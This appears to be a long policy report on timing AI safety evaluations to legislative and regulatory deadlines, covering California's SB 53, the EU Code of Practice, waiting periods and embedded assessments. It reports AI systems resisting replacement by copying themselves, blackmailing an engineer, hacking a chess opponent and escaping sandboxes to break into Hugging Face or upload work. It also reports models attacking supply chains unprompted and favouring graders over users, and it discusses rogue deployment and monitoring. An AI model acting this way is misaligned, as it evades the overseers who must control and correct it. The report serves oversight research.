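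Calibration could work for other quick measures too. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) divides the estimated time a task would take without AI by the time a person spent on it with AI. The researcher estimated the time spent by adding up the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message to the model. If a task took two hours with AI and would have taken five without it, the time saving is 2.5-fold. This method needs no control group, but the five hours is a guess, and only a trial can show whether such guesses tend to be too high.

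### Reusing the data from an earlier trial

*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to reuse individual participants' results when testing successive versions of a model that identifies patients at high risk of a disease. When a new version appears, researchers run it on the records of everyone in the old trial. If both versions class a patient as high-risk, the patient would have received the same care under either, so the old result can be reused. The new trial mainly has to recruit people whom only the new version identifies.

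Reusing results from earlier model versions cut the number of new participants by 46.6% and saved more than $2.8 million in a simulated series of breast cancer screening trials. The savings depend on how often the versions agree. Across six pairs of models, between 2.5% and 64.8% of the patients in the new model's top-risk group were also in the old model's. The method also requires similar patients, the same outcome measures and doctors who follow both versions' advice equally.

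The method of reusing a medical risk model's results to evaluate its next version doesn't transfer easily to chatbots. A risk model gives one answer per patient, so researchers can calculate what the new version would have predicted. In an uplift trial, each question depends on the model's previous answer, so nobody knows what a participant would have asked a different model. The method might suit safeguards that either block or allow each request. An evaluator could run the updated safeguard on old requests and have experts review only those that the two versions handle differently.

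### Standing trials

An uplift trial that adds each new model as a treatment, as RECOVERY did with new drugs, is a platform trial. Such trials have a single protocol, a shared control group and decision rules fixed in advance, according to *Challenges and Opportunities in Statistical Analyses and Designs for Neuroscience Clinical Trials* (2026). The Center for Global Development, a think tank, notes that a trial can take two years or longer, by which time the model it tested may no longer be available. A platform trial keeps its staff, tasks and methods when the model changes.

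Three separate trials with 75 people in each group need 450 people, but one trial that tests three models at the same time against a shared control group needs only 300. However, an unusually weak control group would make all three models look helpful. If a fourth model arrives a year later, the organisers need new control participants, because people's skills and the tools available to them will have changed. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) lists multiple comparisons and the exact definition of the effect to be measured among the open problems with platform trials.

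METR's post on the biology trial mentions a "continuous" version, in which new participants would join as new models come out, but only as a possibility for a period when decision-makers need constant evidence. METR's repeated studies of software developers' productivity show how this could go wrong. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* quotes METR as saying that more and more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The developers who expect the most benefit from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so METR thought its estimate of the speed-up was too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part.

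McCaslin and colleagues warn that search engines increasingly include AI, which could expose participants in the control group to it even if they follow the rules. This problem will probably get worse the longer a standing trial runs.

An evaluator can give the control group an older model, as METR did when it compared Claude Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.6. People are more likely to accept an older model than no AI. But the developer has to keep that model available, and the evaluator learns only how much better the new model is than the old one. To estimate the total effect of AI, the evaluator has to multiply the gains from successive comparisons, and the errors accumulate. If each of four comparisons has a margin of error of about 20%, the margin for the product is about 40%, assuming the errors are independent.

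### Standing reviews

Evaluators can also run a permanent review rather than a permanent trial. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to periodically assess each AI company as a whole and combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. The reviews would draw on capability tests, forecasts, real-world effects and information from the companies. The questionnaire that OpenAI updated for GPT-5.6 Sol came from a pilot of these reviews. Lawmakers could also use continuously updated reviews.

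A company-wide review can cover models the company uses internally, and it doesn't have to fit into the days before a launch. It also gives the small-step argument a recent starting point. Between reviews, the evaluator would test each new model lightly and bring the next full review forward if the model exceeded the forecast, solved a task all its predecessors had failed, or differed from them in a way the last review hadn't considered.

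## Timing experiments to bills, codes and regulations

Researchers get several chances to influence a law. Before a bill exists, a finding can draw attention to a problem and lead a legislator to write one. Later findings can shape the first draft, the changes committees make and the last amendments before the vote. If the law leaves details to an agency, the public can usually comment on the agency's draft rules. Officials then write guidance to implement the law, and some laws require them to review it regularly. Less can be changed as the text advances, so a finding that arrives in December can affect what a bill is about, while one that arrives the following August may change only a number or a definition.

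### California's yearly calendar

The California Legislature sets its deadlines in advance, so a planner can work backwards from them. The official dates below come from the California State Senate's *2025 Tentative Legislative Calendar* (2024) and *2026 Tentative Legislative Calendar* (2026). Results must arrive early enough for staff to read them and legislators to agree on new wording before each deadline. The number of weeks allowed for this is an assumption.

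| What evidence can still change | Deadline in 2025 | Deadline in 2026 | Weeks allowed | Last useful date in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone writes a bill (requests to the Legislature's lawyers) | 24 January | 23 January | 6 | 13 December 2024 |
| What the bill covers (introduction) | 21 February | 20 February | 3 | 31 January |
| The main duties (first house's policy committee, for bills that cost the state money) | 2 May | 24 April | 3 | 11 April |
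| The main duties again (second house's policy committee) | 18 July | 2 July | 3 | 27 June |
| Provisions that cost money (second house's fiscal committee) | 29 August | 14 August | 2 | 15 August |
| Exact wording (amendments on the floor) | 5 September | 21 August | 1 | 29 August |
| Whether the governor signs or vetoes | 12 October | 30 September | 4 | 14 September |

In 2025 the Legislature had 33 weeks between the deadline for requesting a bill and the last day for passing one, but it spent a month of that time in summer recess. The last row allows four weeks because the governor can sign a bill well before the signing deadline.

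A finding that arrives after the deadline for introducing bills can still influence legislation, since a legislator can amend an existing bill to address it. A bill introduced in an odd-numbered year can also carry over to the next year. Bills from 2025 that were still in their first house had until 31 January 2026 to pass it.

The California Budget & Policy Center's *State Budget Process and Legislative Process* explains that legislative leaders set most of these deadlines each year, and that the final one in odd-numbered years is typically in September. The next two-year session convenes on 7 December 2026. Someone planning for 2027 should therefore start from the 2025 dates and check them against the official 2027 calendar.

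### A federal comment period

When a US federal agency proposes a rule, it normally publishes the text and takes written comments for 30 to 60 days. In September 2024, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that developers of the largest models report regularly on their safety tests. It published the proposal on 11 September and closed comments on 11 October, 22 working days later. A research team that needed two weeks to write and clear its comment would have needed its results by 27 September, 12 working days after publication. That is enough time to run a prepared task suite, but far too little for the ten-week propensity test described earlier.

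An agency has to respond to significant comments when it issues a final rule, so it can't ignore a relevant finding that arrives on time. Agencies list the rules they are working on in the Unified Agenda, which the government publishes twice a year. A team that reads it can start its experiment months before the comment period opens. However, a proposed rule may never become final. President Trump revoked the order behind the 2024 proposal in January 2025, before the bureau had issued a final version.

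### What research on policymaking says about timing

Oliver, Innvar and colleagues (2014) reviewed 145 studies for *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence by policymakers*. The most commonly reported barriers were poor access to research, a lack of relevant research, and no time or opportunity to use it. Policymakers' limited research skills and the cost of using evidence came next. Contact and collaboration between researchers and policymakers ranked alongside timely access to good research among the things that helped.

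An earlier review by Innvær and colleagues (2002) covered 24 studies of health policymakers. Timely, relevant research and personal contact each helped in 13 of them. A researcher who talks to committee staff learns when the committee will meet and which clauses are still open, so personal contact helps with timing too.

A serious weakness of this evidence is that most of the studies relied on what people thought had helped or hindered them, and few traced whether research changed a decision. An official who ignored a study for political reasons may find it easier to say that it came too late. The reviews give good reason to think that late evidence is often useless, but they don't show how much timely evidence influences decisions.

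*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, uses interviews about health and transport policy in Washington to explain why chances for change are short. Kingdon described three "streams" that run largely separately. In the first, people come to see a condition as a problem. In the second, specialists work out proposals, often for years. The third is politics, including elections, public mood and pressure from interest groups. Major change becomes likely when someone joins all three during a "policy window". A window may open on a known date, such as when a law expires, or after a disaster. It closes when officials believe they have dealt with the problem, or when attention moves elsewhere.

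If Kingdon is right, researchers usually need to have the result of a long experiment, and ideally a proposal that uses it, before the policy window opens.

### California, from SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 would have required safety protocols before the training of the most expensive AI models, along with independent audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then asked a group of experts to produce such an analysis, which gave researchers an opportunity to contribute evidence on a roughly known schedule.

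| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 18 March 2025 | The expert group publishes a draft report |
| 8 April 2025 | Comments on the draft close |
| 17 June 2025 | The group publishes its final report |
| 5 September 2025 | Legislators amend Wiener's new bill, SB 53, on the last day for floor amendments |
| 11 September 2025 | An Assembly committee considers the amended bill |
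| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |

The public had 15 working days to comment on the draft, and the group received more than 60 submissions. It kept adding evidence after comments closed, and the final version drew on OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini and on Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, which was less than four weeks old. In September, *What They Are Saying*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, quoted the group's conclusion that evidence of weapons and loss-of-control risks had grown since the March draft. A finding published in late May could therefore reach the governor that autumn without the researchers contacting a legislator.

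The final report was also well timed for the bill. SB 53 had already passed the Senate, and Wiener added the main transparency duties in July, while the bill was in the Assembly. The group had published the report ten days before the last useful date for the Assembly's policy committee. A five-week delay would have made it miss the committee's deadline.

#### How old the evidence was

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, summarised the evidence for legislators. The table lists nine studies or tests cited there and how old each was at the hearing on 11 September 2025.

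| Finding | First published | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Altered drug-design software proposed 40,000 potential chemical weapons within six hours | March 2022 | 42 months |
| GPT-4 tried to hire a person to solve a puzzle meant to block bots | March 2023 | 30 months |
| Students using chatbots identified four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour | June 2023 | 27 months |
| Language models flattered their users | October 2023 | 23 months |
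| A chatbot with personal information was more persuasive than people | March 2024 | 18 months |
| A model due for replacement copied itself over its successor | December 2024 | 9 months |
| Models losing at chess tried to hack their opponent | February 2025 | 7 months |
| Bots posing as people argued with Reddit users | April 2025 | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4 threatened to blackmail an engineer in a test scenario | May 2025 | 4 months |

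The median age of the findings was 18 months. Those about deception and loss of control were fairly recent, but the two on weapons were 27 and 42 months old, and neither came from a controlled trial of what people could do with a current model. Yet the bill's definition of catastrophic risk lists expert-level help with such weapons as the first danger.

Active Site's laboratory trial could have helped to fill this gap. Its last session was on 22 August 2025, two weeks before the deadline for floor amendments and 38 days before Newsom signed the bill, but the paper came out in February 2026. A short early report of the main comparison might have reached the governor, and it would have given both sides better evidence to debate than a classroom exercise from 2023. It probably wouldn't have changed the outcome, because SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose how they manage risks, and the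 case for disclosure doesn't depend on beginners already succeeding in a laboratory.

As with early checkpoints, if an older model succeeded at a dangerous task, later models probably can too, but they may also succeed where it failed. Staff should therefore check the date of a reassuring result more carefully than that of an alarming one.

The staff analysis also seems to have kept passages from earlier versions. Its examples of modern frontier models included Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although it cited the Claude 4 system card elsewhere and GPT-5 had been public for five weeks. Researchers can benefit from this, since a finding that enters the first analysis of a bill may stay there until the final vote, but it is worth sending staff a correction when a newer result replaces it.

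#### What changed in the last weeks

After the committee's first vote on the transparency duties, legislators narrowed the bill in many ways. Among other things, they:

- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million a year
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- removed risk assessments of internally used models from public disclosure.

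The final text was printed only days before the hearing, and the committee's staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. A research team that had spent the summer testing how well audits work would have had almost no notice that the clause its work was meant to inform had been removed. The committee also met during two weeks that the official calendar had reserved for floor sessions, so even published dates can change at the end of a session.

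### The European Code of Practice

Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Independent experts drafted the code with nearly 1,000 participants, starting with a meeting on 30 September 2024, and published three drafts for comment.

| Version | Published | Comments closed | Working days for comments |
|---|---|---|---|
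| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 10 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 19, including public holidays |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 13 |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | – | – |

If a participant needed a week to write a comment, a new result had to be ready by 21 November for the first draft, 8 January for the second and 23 March for the third. Hardly any experiment could have started after a draft appeared and met that draft's deadline. But the first draft already showed which subjects the Code would cover. A team that began a ten-week propensity test on 14 November would have had its result by 23 January, two months before the last useful date for the third draft. When a text goes through several drafts, researchers should therefore use the first to choose a question and plan to have the answer ready for a later round.

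The Code came out 102 days after the final round of public comments closed, a gap much longer than the comment periods. The AI Act had called for the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025, so it was ten weeks late. During the gap, OpenAI released o3 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The drafters could still consider what was learned from those releases, but the public had no further formal round in which to raise it.

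The age of the evidence is harder to establish for the Code than for SB 53, because the final text does not credit its commitments and measures to particular experiments. This includes the measure on 20 business days for evaluations. One major source is the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also chaired one of the Code's working groups. The report's first full edition was six weeks old when the third draft of the Code appeared and more than five months old when the Code was final, and much of the research it summarised was older.

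California's expert group could more easily use recent findings, because it cited its sources and kept updating them until shortly before publication. The Code's drafters had to agree on wording that companies would sign, and reopening a measure for each new system card would have made that harder. A published list of the findings behind each measure would have let outsiders see which measures needed review.

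### Having the evidence ready

Researchers have three main ways to deliver evidence faster than a new experiment would allow.

The first is a rapid review, which gathers existing studies on a narrow question and leaves out or simplifies some steps of a full systematic review. In a 2017 study by Borah and colleagues, full medical reviews took an average of 67 weeks from registration to publication. Canada's McMaster Health Forum has offered policymakers rapid reviews in 3, 10 or 30 business days. Reviewers save time by, for example, searching fewer databases and having one person instead of two decide which studies to include. In a 2020 experiment by Gartlehner and colleagues, single reviewers missed 13% of the relevant studies when screening abstracts, compared with 3% for pairs.

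Missing one study in eight may be acceptable when there are dozens with similar results, but few AI questions have that many studies. A reviewer asking whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory would have missed most of the evidence by overlooking Active Site's trial. The literature is small enough that two people could screen it in a few days. For AI questions, the reviewer should keep the second screener and save time by narrowing the question and shortening the write-up.

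Another approach is to maintain a standing synthesis and publish updates to it. The International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025, with a late note from Bengio on test results for o3 that had come out after the main text was finished. A yearly report was then considered too slow, so shorter "key updates" followed in October and November 2025, before the second full edition in February 2026. The first update came out on 15 October, 16 days after Newsom had signed SB 53 and three months after the EU had published its Code. California and the EU therefore had to rely on the January edition while finalizing their texts. Publishing the update in mid-August would have helped California more than adding another one in November. A standing synthesis can't follow every legislature, but it could time its updates to the calendars of a few important ones.

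Finally, a team can keep short briefs ready for several possible bills, each covering one type of clause, such as audits, incident reports or the definition of a covered model. Each brief should give the finding, the model and date of the test, the wording the finding supports and the result that would overturn it. When a bill appears, the team updates the relevant briefs in a day or two. For example, UK AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without permission in simulations bears on clauses about incident reports and internal use of models, but it is little help in deciding where to set a revenue threshold.

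Briefs also help keep research useful when a bill is amended late. Research on audits lost its immediate use in California when legislators dropped the audit requirement in 2025. Illinois made yearly audits compulsory ten months later, so a brief written for California legislators could have been useful there.

### Laws that let evidence arrive later

A legislature can leave some questions for after the vote by scheduling reviews, letting an agency adjust the details or requiring companies to produce data.

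#### Reviews and delegated rules

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, about three weeks before the likely deadline for requesting bills, which is tight but workable.

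Under the final law, the department can only recommend changes to the definitions. A finding published in February 2027 would normally enter the recommendations due in January 2028. The Legislature could then pass a bill by the end of August 2028, and the new definition would take effect in January 2029, almost two years after the finding. An urgency bill could take effect immediately, but it needs a two-thirds majority. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that earlier drafts would have let the attorney general change the definitions directly. The attorney general could then have acted without waiting for a legislative session, although California agencies must normally take comments for at least 45 days.

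The argument for having legislators set the definitions, which is slower, is that definitions decide which companies the law covers, and elected officials should answer for that choice. Companies also get more notice of changes. The European AI Act allows faster updates. It presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risks, but the European Commission can amend that threshold, and a scientific panel can alert the Commission to dangerous models below it. This approach suits evidence that changes every few months, provided the agency has staff who can judge that evidence.

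#### Duties to produce data

SB 53 also requires companies to provide evidence. Large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments by the day they release a model, and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. From January 2027, the state's emergency office must send the Legislature a yearly summary of these incidents.

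A short list of incidents isn't necessarily reassuring, because near misses may go unrecorded. These would be much more common and could give an earlier warning, but late in the process legislators restricted some types of incident to those that cause actual harm. The theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it leads to death or injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, which counts even if nobody is hurt.

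Developers must also send the emergency office a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Maheshwari and colleagues point out that SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Code all call for such reports, and they propose a common format that would satisfy all three. It would let officials compare companies and see changes over time. Outside researchers will benefit less, because California keeps these summaries confidential.

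Illinois went further on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which made the state the first to require independent audits of large developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law calls for a yearly "independent audit of compliance" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). Companies must publish redacted versions of the audits and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*).

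A compliance audit will show whether a company followed the law and its own safety framework. It won't necessarily measure how dangerous the company's models are, so it doesn't replace capability tests or uplift trials. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and its audit requirement a year later. Anyone who wants to use the published audits as evidence for another law should therefore plan for 2028 or 2029.

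### Acting early or waiting for evidence

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma", which the California committee's staff quoted to legislators. Rules based on weak evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary. But if lawmakers wait for strong evidence and AI abilities jump suddenly, society may be unprepared, and it may be too late to prevent harm.

The best argument for waiting is that early rules can target the wrong thing. In his veto message, Newsom warned that SB 1047 could create a false sense of security by covering only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Technical progress soon strengthened this objection. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that needed less computing power to train than people had expected. Developers were also getting better results by letting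 models use more computing power to answer questions, which a threshold based on training doesn't count. Once a law sets its scope, companies build their compliance around it, and changing that scope takes another political fight.

Those who favour acting early reply that the demand for more evidence never ends, and that the companies under scrutiny control much of the evidence. California's expert group cited tobacco as a warning. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, but US cigarette packs carried no health warning until 1966, and in the meantime manufacturers funded work that made the question look open. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that requiring a high standard of proof for any regulation can itself lead regulators to neglect serious risks. They recommend starting with rules that make companies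 disclose information.

Legislative calendars strengthen the case against waiting for a study, because missing a deadline by a few days can delay a law by a year. A California bill that missed the final vote in September 2025 by a week could still have passed in 2026, but it would normally have taken effect in January 2027 instead of January 2026. A three-month study is therefore worth waiting for only if its findings justify a year without the law. Legislators may instead be able to pass the bill now and add the findings later.

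The year between the two California bills is a rough test of what waiting achieves. The expert group found that the evidence of danger had grown during that time, yet the law became weaker, losing the audits and the duty to take precautions before training. Waiting produced a better account of the risks and a bill that Anthropic supported and the Senate passed 37 to 0, but not a law that matched the evidence more closely. This suggests that political acceptability shaped the result more than new findings did.

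*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma, because the law makes companies generate evidence that can inform later laws. This works well for risks that build up gradually and leave time to respond, but badly for a sudden disaster, and a disclosure law doesn't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model in the meantime. How early to act should depend mostly on whether it is easier to undo the harm from acting too early or too late. A legislature can repeal a reporting duty within a year or two, but nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Disclosure duties therefore need less proof than licences or bans. Legislatures can also pass a bill now whose stricter duties begin only if a named test gives a specified result, much like the tables developers and evaluators can agree on before a release.

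### Working back from the next Congress

The US Congress that convenes in January 2027 will sit for two years. Members can introduce bills at any time, and unfinished bills lapse when the two years end. A new Congress is one of Kingdon's predictable openings, but it has no equivalent of California's published deadlines. Under recent rules, a House committee could give as little as three days' notice of a markup, the meeting at which it amends a bill and votes on it.

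A planner therefore has to guess the date. The annual defence bill is a reasonable target, because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades and committees usually mark it up in spring or early summer. Suppose the markup is on 26 May 2027, and a team wants to contribute the result of a propensity test built from scratch. Members' staff need the result three weeks before the markup to draft an amendment, and the team needs two weeks before that to write its brief and have outsiders check it, so the result must be final by 21 April.

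| Dates in 2027 | Work |
|---|---|
| 4–26 January | Ask committee staff which clauses they are considering, and choose the question |
| 27 January–9 February | Define the misconduct to measure |
| 10 February–9 March | Write and debug the scenarios |
| 10–23 March | Test older models |
| 24 March–6 April | Spare time for delays |
| 7–13 April | Test the newest public model |
| 14–20 April | Score, analyse and review the results |
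| 21 April–4 May | Write the brief, and repeat the main test on any newer model |
| 5 May | Send the brief to committee staff |
| 26 May | Markup |

The repeat test matters because the main test takes place six weeks before the markup, and six weeks is close to the median gap between a leading company's frontier releases in early 2026. Without the repeat, an opponent could dismiss the finding as applying only to an older model. If the markup comes two weeks early, the team can give up the spare time and still deliver three weeks before it. If the committee postpones the markup, the team can use the extra weeks to test more models.

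A team with a finished task suite could start as late as 7 April. A laboratory trial on the scale of Active Site's takes at least a year, so it would have had to start by April 2026 to meet the same date. A trial begun in December 2026 could produce results by December 2027, about six months before the 2028 defence bill. It would need its first participants by the summer of 2027, before anyone knows what that bill will contain. Its organisers should therefore measure something relevant to many possible clauses, such as how often beginners succeed with and without AI, and use faster tests in the spring of 2028 to answer questions about particular wording.

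## Changing the testing schedule itself

Preparation, staging and reuse all work within the time a developer allows before launch. Developers and governments could instead change the schedule. They could set a waiting period before launch, give evaluators access while a model is still in training, or test whole companies on a calendar separate from model launches. The value of each change depends on when a model can first do harm.

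### Whether release is still the deadline

Testing before public release suits the risk that members of the public will misuse a model. A person who wants help with a biological weapon can't use a model that only the developer's staff can access, unless someone steals it. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) therefore calls for mandatory US vetting to decide whether frontier models are safe to release.

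Other dangers begin before launch, because developers already use new models for their own coding and research. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warned that internal use could pose unacceptable risks, and that even storing a powerful model's weights could, because they might be stolen. In July 2026, OpenAI models got around limits on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concludes that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, wrote that release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", according to Axios.

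AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* extends the argument to later models. A company uses one model to help build the next, so a misaligned model that does most of the research could pass its aims on to its successor. Evaluators who wait until that successor is about to launch will probably be too late, because it may be able to appear safe and the company will be under strong pressure to release something so useful.

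Internal use can also reveal problems that earlier tests missed. OpenAI describes a long-running model that spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so it could upload its work to a public site. The company paused internal access and restored it weeks later. OpenAI cites such episodes as a reason to deploy models gradually and learn from each step. That is a fair argument for limited, closely watched internal use, but it means the first experiment takes place on the company's real systems.

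The deadline for a test depends on the danger it measures. Release remains the deadline for uplift trials, which measure what outsiders could do with a model. Tests for sabotage, scheming or unsanctioned hacking are due earlier, before the developer's staff start using the model for ordinary work. Kwon and Casper (2026) found that the ambiguous scope of European and American rules can leave such internal systems without oversight.

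### Compulsory waiting periods

A waiting period can block a model's release, its internal use or the training of later versions. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a LessWrong post from November, proposes a law that would block internal use. The developer would file a hash of each checkpoint with an auditor. The hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights, would let the auditor tell if the developer later used a different version. For a set number of days, staff could use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would be 10 days at first and might later rise to 90, since some problems, such as those of models working in swarms or over long periods, take longer to find.

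The rule would cover a family of models as soon as any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Models below a fixed level of ability would be exempt. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named checkpoint, such as a patched model needed to counter another model that was already causing damage. Training could continue during the wait, because a ban on training would give developers a reason to set aside fewer checkpoints for testing.

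Under this rule, each checkpoint has its own waiting period. Suppose a developer files a new checkpoint every week. With a 10-day wait, the newest version its staff can use is 10 to 17 days old, and testers have one or two waiting checkpoints at a time. With a 90-day wait, testers have 12 or 13, so they would have to study a few closely and check the rest for large changes.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for a law with a narrower block. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. An agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself. Its wait starts when training ends and exempts safety and security research, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期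 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

The table shows what would fit into each period if an evaluator had the model throughout.

| Wait in calendar days | Working days | What would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6–8 | A propensity test with existing scenarios |
| 14 | 10 | METR's time-horizon measurement, if little goes wrong |
| 60 | 42–44 | The eight weeks of sessions in a trial like Active Site's, with almost no time for analysis |
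| 90 | 64–65 | The same sessions with a month for analysis, or a ten-week propensity test built from scratch |

Outside evaluators might get none of this time. In annawang's scenario the developer does the testing, so a law meant to produce independent evidence would also have to guarantee outsiders access during the wait, and there would have to be enough of them to do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the staffing problem about a proposal for compulsory evaluation by US CAISI, which would let developers launch if the agency missed its deadline. The requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

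A wait could instead end when the developer meets a condition, so that a company couldn't just let the time pass. But someone would have to define the condition. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* reports a literature search that found no solid framework for deciding when a paused model may return to use, except for standards on protecting model weights. Until such a framework exists, a fixed wait that an agency can extend for stated reasons is easier to enforce.

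*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI development to estimate how much a waiting period for each new AI model would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). A 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays were this short because companies carried on their research with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock count this against the proposal, since Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two. The result is more encouraging for someone planning experiments, because evaluators could gain 60 days with every new AI model while delaying superintelligence by only about four months in total.

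In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes instead that companies be allowed to use only publicly released models for their own research. The AI Futures Project also favours public release before internal research use for models that can nearly or fully automate AI research. Release would then become the main deadline for testing again, because tests finished before launch would also precede the riskiest internal use. But companies would have a new reason to launch early, and without a minimum testing period, testers could get even less time with a model before its release.

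### Testing during training

Evaluators can also start before the model is finished. The developer gives them a series of checkpoints and, ideally, training records. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that some companies already schedule their own tests during training as part of their safety policies.

A series of checkpoints can show when a behaviour appears and whether it is growing. In earlier joint work, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, models increasingly favoured the preferences of whatever was grading them over users' instructions. An evaluator with only the final checkpoint could have measured this tendency but not its growth.

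Suppose a model misbehaves in 4 of 200 independent runs at the first checkpoint and 8 of 200 at the second. Chance could easily explain the difference. If the model misbehaves in 16 of 200 runs at the third checkpoint, a test for a trend across all three gives a z-score of about 2.8, which is strong evidence of a rise while the developer can still change the training.

Evaluators who test checkpoints during training may spend much of their effort on versions nobody will use. A behaviour can disappear later in training, and the developer may abandon the whole run. Checkpoints and training records also reveal how the company builds its models, so access to them is harder to negotiate than a connection to a finished model. Evaluators can reduce the wasted work by staging it and running only a small, cheap set of tests on every checkpoint.

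### Assessing a whole company

METR has piloted its plan to review whole companies instead of single launches. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the pilot, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and ran from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission.

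Evaluators know the dates of a periodic assessment in advance, so they can reserve staff and computing power for it and run the same tests at every company in the same month. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this approach much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing a single model at launch. Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes a related argument for regulating the company instead of the model, with duties that begin once its yearly spending on research or computing power reaches a set level. A company could not escape such duties by keeping its best model private.

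The pilot window lasted 21 working days, but METR published its report on 19 May, nine weeks after the window closed. METR spent part of that time preparing private reports for each company and agreeing on what it could disclose. By then it expected the risk to rise substantially within months, and it had only tentative plans for another round in late 2026. A model finished just after the March window could therefore be in internal use for more than half a year before the next assessment, unless a light test or a serious incident brought it forward.

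### Working inside the developer

An embedded assessment lets outsiders use a developer's systems, talk to its staff and read its documents much as an employee could, usually while working in its offices. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors work similarly. The first two attempts in AI were short. One METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, but they could not query the model involved.

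In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work continuously. Models and internal practices change quickly, and an evaluator who leaves can't check whether a correction still works a month later. Evaluators would do extra investigations after incidents or major changes and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The developer would say which recommendations it planned to adopt. At the early-2026 pace, a quarterly report would cover about two frontier releases from a leading company. Where continuous work isn't yet possible, Charnock and colleagues accept periodic visits of flexible length as a temporary substitute.

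Anthropic announced its arrangements in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), and OpenAI announced its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026). The table also draws on *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) by Apollo Research and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* by Transluce, two of the evaluators. A dash means there is no figure.

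| Developer | Evaluator | Length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR (six people) | Ongoing | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | – | Chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report |
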